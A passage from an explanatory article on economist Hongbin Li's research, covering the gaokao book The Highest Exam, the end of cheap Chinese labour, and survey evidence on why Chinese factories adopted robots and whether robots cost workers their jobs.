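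Siyu Li wanted more on the gap between big cities, county towns and villages, and on how families experience the exam. Hongbin Li discussed the first with Peng. He said poor regions now have well-equipped schools, but good teachers don't want to live there. He suggested reserving some college places for poor areas or families, though he worried that the richest families in a county would take them. The book also applies the idea of a tournament to provincial officials competing on economic growth, where the evidence is much more contested than for students.

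Kirkus Reviews read *The Highest Exam* as an exposé of "vast inequality passing itself off as meritocracy". Jia and Li document that inequality in the book, but Li differs on the remedy. He thinks a system with more room for judgement would give still more to people with money and connections. He is probably right that many Chinese parents believe this, but his comparison with the United States is too loose to prove that it is true.

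The most common complaint about the gaokao is that years of drilling destroy curiosity. The book similarly suggests that an emphasis on obedience and memorisation may hold back innovation. Li was more cautious when speaking to Peng. He said the criticism "could be true" but that there was no concrete evidence for it, and added that the Chinese graduates he meets in the United States are still creative. Those graduates are an unusual group, however, so their creativity is weak evidence about the millions who stayed in China.

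## What did he find about wages and robots in Chinese factories?

### The end of cheap labour

In 1978, when China's economic reforms began, an urban worker earned about $1,004 a year in 2010 prices, or 3 percent of the average American wage. By 1997 the figure had risen only to $1,026. It then grew by almost 14 percent a year, reaching $5,487 in 2010. Li, Lei Li, Binzhen Wu and Yanyan Xiong tried to explain this change in *The End of Cheap Chinese Labor* (2012).

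The dollar figures make the first two decades look worse than they were for Chinese workers, because the yuan fell steeply against the dollar. In yuan, real wages grew by 5.9 percent a year, still far slower than the economy, which grew by 9.9 percent a year. The dollar figures matter to foreign buyers of Chinese goods, who care about the dollar price.

Labour becomes more expensive only when wages grow faster than output per worker. Between 1982 and 1997 output per worker grew by 3.6 percent a year and wages by 1.3 percent, so Chinese labour was getting cheaper. From 1997 to 2010 output per worker grew by 11.3 percent a year and wages by 13.8 percent. This affected labour-intensive industries most. Clothing makers spent 31 percent of the value they added on wages in 1997 and 41 percent in 2010, while steelmakers' share fell from 20 percent to 8 percent. The 2010 figures leave out small firms,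 so these comparisons are rough.

Li and his co-authors pointed to labour market reform, a falling birth rate and a shrinking supply of rural migrants to explain rising wages. Under central planning, officials assigned people to state firms for life and paid them mostly by seniority. In the 1990s the government privatised many of those firms, legalised private ones and let rural people work in the cities. Pay began to follow productivity. An extra year of schooling went with 2.3 percent higher pay in 1988 and about 9 percent in 2000. These simple comparisons ignore selection, but selection would have had to change a great deal in twelve years to account for the rise.

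The evidence that births explain what happened in the late 1990s is weaker. Growth in the labour force slowed only from 1.9 to 1.4 percent a year, and openings at official job centres did not outnumber job seekers until 2010, long after wages had begun to rise quickly. But the supply of migrants was clearly running down. The share of rural people aged 16 to 20 who worked off the farm rose from 24 percent in 1995 to 98 percent in 2007. Factories that wanted more migrants had to attract older people with families, for whom living in a city without a local hukou was harder. Li and his co-authors did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

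They calculated that the average urban wage would reach $20,000 by 2020 if it kept growing at the same pace. That was probably too high. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019), which Li co-wrote, reports that real urban wages grew 10 percent a year in yuan between 2005 and 2016. At that rate, $5,487 would grow to about $14,000 in ten years. That is still a very fast rise, and factory owners had to respond to it.

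### A survey inside the factories

Li started the China Employer-Employee Survey (CEES) with Hong Cheng, Yang Du of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Albert Park of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They began interviewing in 2015 in Guangdong, the coastal province with the most manufacturing. They added Hubei, an inland province, in 2016, and three more provinces in 2018, when they collected data from about 2,000 firms and 20,000 workers. The three were Jiangsu, Sichuan and either Liaoning, according to the 2019 paper, or Jilin, according to Li's page at Stanford University.

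For the 2016 round, the team drew 20 districts in each province and then 50 firms in each district. The chance of selection at both stages was proportional to the number of manufacturing jobs, so a firm with 1,000 workers was about ten times as likely to be drawn as a firm with 100. Interviewers tried to survey the first 36 eligible firms on each list of 50. They also questioned up to ten employees in each firm, including about three managers, all picked at random from the staff list.

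The survey covered 1,115 of 1,326 eligible firms (a response rate of 84 percent) and 8,848 workers. Cheng and colleagues described the data as representative of all Chinese manufacturing. That overstates the coverage of the 2016 round, because the two provinces surveyed, Guangdong and Hubei, had only about a quarter of the country's manufacturing workers.

Cheng, Hongbin Li and Tang Li also used the survey to study how state-owned enterprises perform, and Cheng and Hongbin Li used it with Nicholas Bloom and two others to study management practices. The survey's data on robots was its most novel part. Earlier researchers had mostly had only totals for whole countries or industries, and Hongbin Li and his co-authors could find no previous study, in any country, of which individual firms used robots.

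### Which factories used robots?

Chinese firms bought about 400 industrial robots in 2000 and 87,000, or 30 percent of world sales, in 2016. But only 8.6 percent of the firms in the survey, or about 96, used robots in 2015. The share among all manufacturers was probably lower, because large firms were more likely both to be in the sample and to have robots. Of the firms with robots, 15 percent (about 14 firms) had received a government subsidy for them.

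Car and electronics makers led in using robots, as they do elsewhere, but a firm's industry and province together explained only 9 percent of the variation among firms. Within the same industry and province, firms one standard deviation larger were 8.3 percentage points more likely to use robots, with a 95 percent interval of 6.3 to 10.3.

Li and his co-authors then compared firms of similar size and capital per worker, again within the same industry and province. They looked at 12 characteristics one at a time, and then at all 12 in a single calculation. The table gives five of the results in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

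| Characteristic of the firm | Difference in robot use, one at a time | Difference, all together |
|---|---|---|
| Wages one standard deviation higher | +3.1 (0.4 to 5.8) | +2.3 (−0.6 to 5.2) |
| Voluntary departures one standard deviation higher | +2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) | +2.7 (0.2 to 5.2) |
| Manual work one standard deviation higher | +1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) | +1.3 (−0.3 to 2.9) |
| State-owned or collectively owned | −4.2 (−9.1 to 0.7) | −2.3 (−7.6 to 3.0) |
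| Chief executive in the Communist Party | +2.4 (−1.1 to 5.9) | +4.8 (0.9 to 8.7) |

The first row implies that about 9 in 100 typical firms use robots, compared with about 12 in 100 firms that are alike in size, capital, industry and province but pay wages one standard deviation higher. That wage difference is roughly the gap between a middling payer and a firm that pays more than five in six others. The true number for the higher-paying firms could be anywhere from barely above 9 to nearly 15, and in the combined calculation it could be 9 or slightly fewer.

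Most of the other links are just as uncertain. State firms may be slower to buy robots, perhaps because they respond less to market pressure, but the data is also compatible with no difference. With 12 characteristics tested, one could easily look important by chance. Any of these links could also reflect selection rather than cause and effect.

Later work strengthens the survey's evidence about wages. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, where minimum wages differed. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised the chance that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points. Only 0.19 percent of firms were adopting them, so this was an increase of more than half. The effect was larger among private firms, which fits the idea that state firms are less sensitive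 to labour costs. It was negligible in 2004–2007, when robots were rarer. Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, also found that rising minimum wages affected adoption.

In the survey, robots were more common where workers did manual jobs but no more common where the work was routine, although economists often assume that machines replace routine work first. Li and his co-authors suggested that robots had taken over dirty and dangerous jobs but could not yet do delicate routine ones cheaply. Freeman and colleagues found that minimum wages had a stronger effect in industries with a lot of routine work. The two findings could both be true, since the survey result is about which firms have robots and Freeman's is about which firms buy them when labour costs rise.

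### Did robots cost workers their jobs?

Li and his co-authors inferred from the survey that few workers had lost their jobs to robots. In an average firm, 31 percent of the workforce quit in a year and 13 percent were let go. If firms were replacing workers with robots, the firms with robots should have had more involuntary departures, but they did not. The estimated link was −0.3 percentage points, with an interval of about −2.5 to 1.9. Firms with robots did have more voluntary departures, and Li and his co-authors took this to mean that firms bought robots because they couldn't keep their workers.

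This reading is reasonable, but the evidence is thin for such an important conclusion. It comes from one year and fewer than 100 firms with robots. Some of those firms may have bought their robots and cut staff years earlier. The figures on departures came from managers, who may describe a departure as voluntary even if the worker's job had become much worse.

A more serious problem is that a firm with so much turnover can shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and 310 of them quit during the year. If it buys robots and hires only 200 replacements, it has 110 fewer jobs. Interviewers questioned only people on a factory's payroll, so the survey omits the 110 people who would have been hired, as well as people who lost jobs at a competitor without robots.

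Li and his co-authors also quoted a newspaper report that is consistent with this. Officials in Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong, had subsidised firms to replace workers with robots. According to *People's Daily*, the central government's newspaper, the scheme cut 71,000 jobs. The deputy mayor stressed that more than three-quarters of the firms had kept or increased their workforce, which is compatible with job cuts at the rest.

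Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, took a better approach by following people instead of firms. They used national survey data on 7,098 people who had non-farm wage jobs in 2010 and were interviewed again up to 2016, whether or not they still had work.

They measured each city's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 2000. If electronics employed 30 percent of workers in one city and 5 percent in another, and the industry added 10 robots per thousand workers nationally, exposure rose by 3 per thousand in the first city and by 0.5 in the second. Chinese industries might buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, such as a local labour shortage, so the researchers used only the part of the increase that matched the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries. That part should reflect improvements in the technology.

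Giuntella and colleagues found that one standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered a person's chance of being employed by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent. Those who kept working earned about 8 percent less per hour but worked about 8 percent more hours, so their annual earnings did not clearly change. The losses fell mainly on people with less schooling, with no significant effect on the employment of those with at least three years of college. Older workers were more likely to retire early, and younger workers were more likely to take technical training.

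The results on pay are less secure than those on employment, because they cover fewer people and stop in 2014. The study also compares cities, so it would miss any benefit that robots brought to every city equally, such as cheaper goods. But the employment result held when the researchers left out electronics, the industry that most affected their estimate, and when they accounted for trade and foreign investment.

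Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) reported a more positive result in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* Among places where exports had slowed, employment grew slightly more, by about 0.16 percentage points, in those with many new robots than in those with few. They measured the number of jobs in a place, while Giuntella and colleagues followed people who already had jobs. Both results can be true because a city can add jobs overall while many of its older workers lose theirs.

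Firms with robots may grow as well. In an earlier version of the study of minimum wages, Freeman (2020) reported that firms using robots employed more people, even though one robot did the work of about 15. A firm that produces more cheaply can sell more and hire for the jobs that robots can't do. But some of those sales may be taken from rivals, which would hurt the rivals' workers.

Li and his co-authors may therefore have been right that firms with robots dismissed few people. But it does not follow from their data that robots did little harm to Chinese workers in general, and the study by Giuntella and colleagues is good evidence against that claim for less educated workers.

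### Why did China welcome robots?

Li and his co-authors interviewed employers and workers and did not find people nervous about losing jobs to robots. They explained this lack of concern differently for the government, employers and workers.

Worried about a shrinking workforce, the government set a target in 2015 of 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, three times the level at the time. Many Chinese people blame technological weakness for the foreign invasions that began with the Opium War in the 1840s, so officials could present robots as part of a national recovery. Li and his co-authors counted 346 reports on industrial robots in *People's Daily* over ten years. The reports mentioned a technological or robot "revolution" 206 times and job losses or unemployment 85 times, usually in a positive tone.

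Employers wanted robots because workers were expensive and kept leaving. Workers could leave a bad job for a better one while wages were rising by 10 percent a year. But Li and his co-authors noted that China's unions are not independent and that manual workers have trouble making themselves heard. If they are right, the calm they found may partly reflect that difficulty, and it is poor evidence that workers had nothing to fear.

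*Robot Inc*, a Stanford King Center on Global Development article about the 2019 study, reports Li's view that workers' attitudes might change, especially if growth faltered. He also thought that cheap robots would help China remain a manufacturing power. In 2012 he and his co-authors had expected clothing and electronics factories to move to countries such as India and Vietnam, but by 2019 he and his co-authors on the robot study thought that China's electronics industry would probably keep expanding.

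China has kept buying robots. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The next four countries together installed fewer than 130,000. Electronics makers in China installed 96,400, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), more than all factories in the United States and Japan combined.

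In 2016 China had 19 percent of the world's working robots, while Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany together had 53 percent. SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a summary of the 2019 paper, claims that China uses more robots than those four countries combined, but the paper does not support this. The brief's evidence is about robots installed in 2019, not robots in use.

The claim has since become true. China had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That was about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the second most, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The four together therefore had at most about 1.8 million.

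In 2019, Li and his co-authors thought that delicate routine work, such as fitting parts into mobile phones, was still too hard to automate cheaply. The federation now says that advances in AI, machine vision and sensing are allowing robots to do new kinds of work. The Chinese government's plan for 2026–2030 directs AI research towards such physical uses. If robots become good enough at delicate work, they will compete with people whose jobs they could not do cheaply when Li's team visited the factories in 2016.
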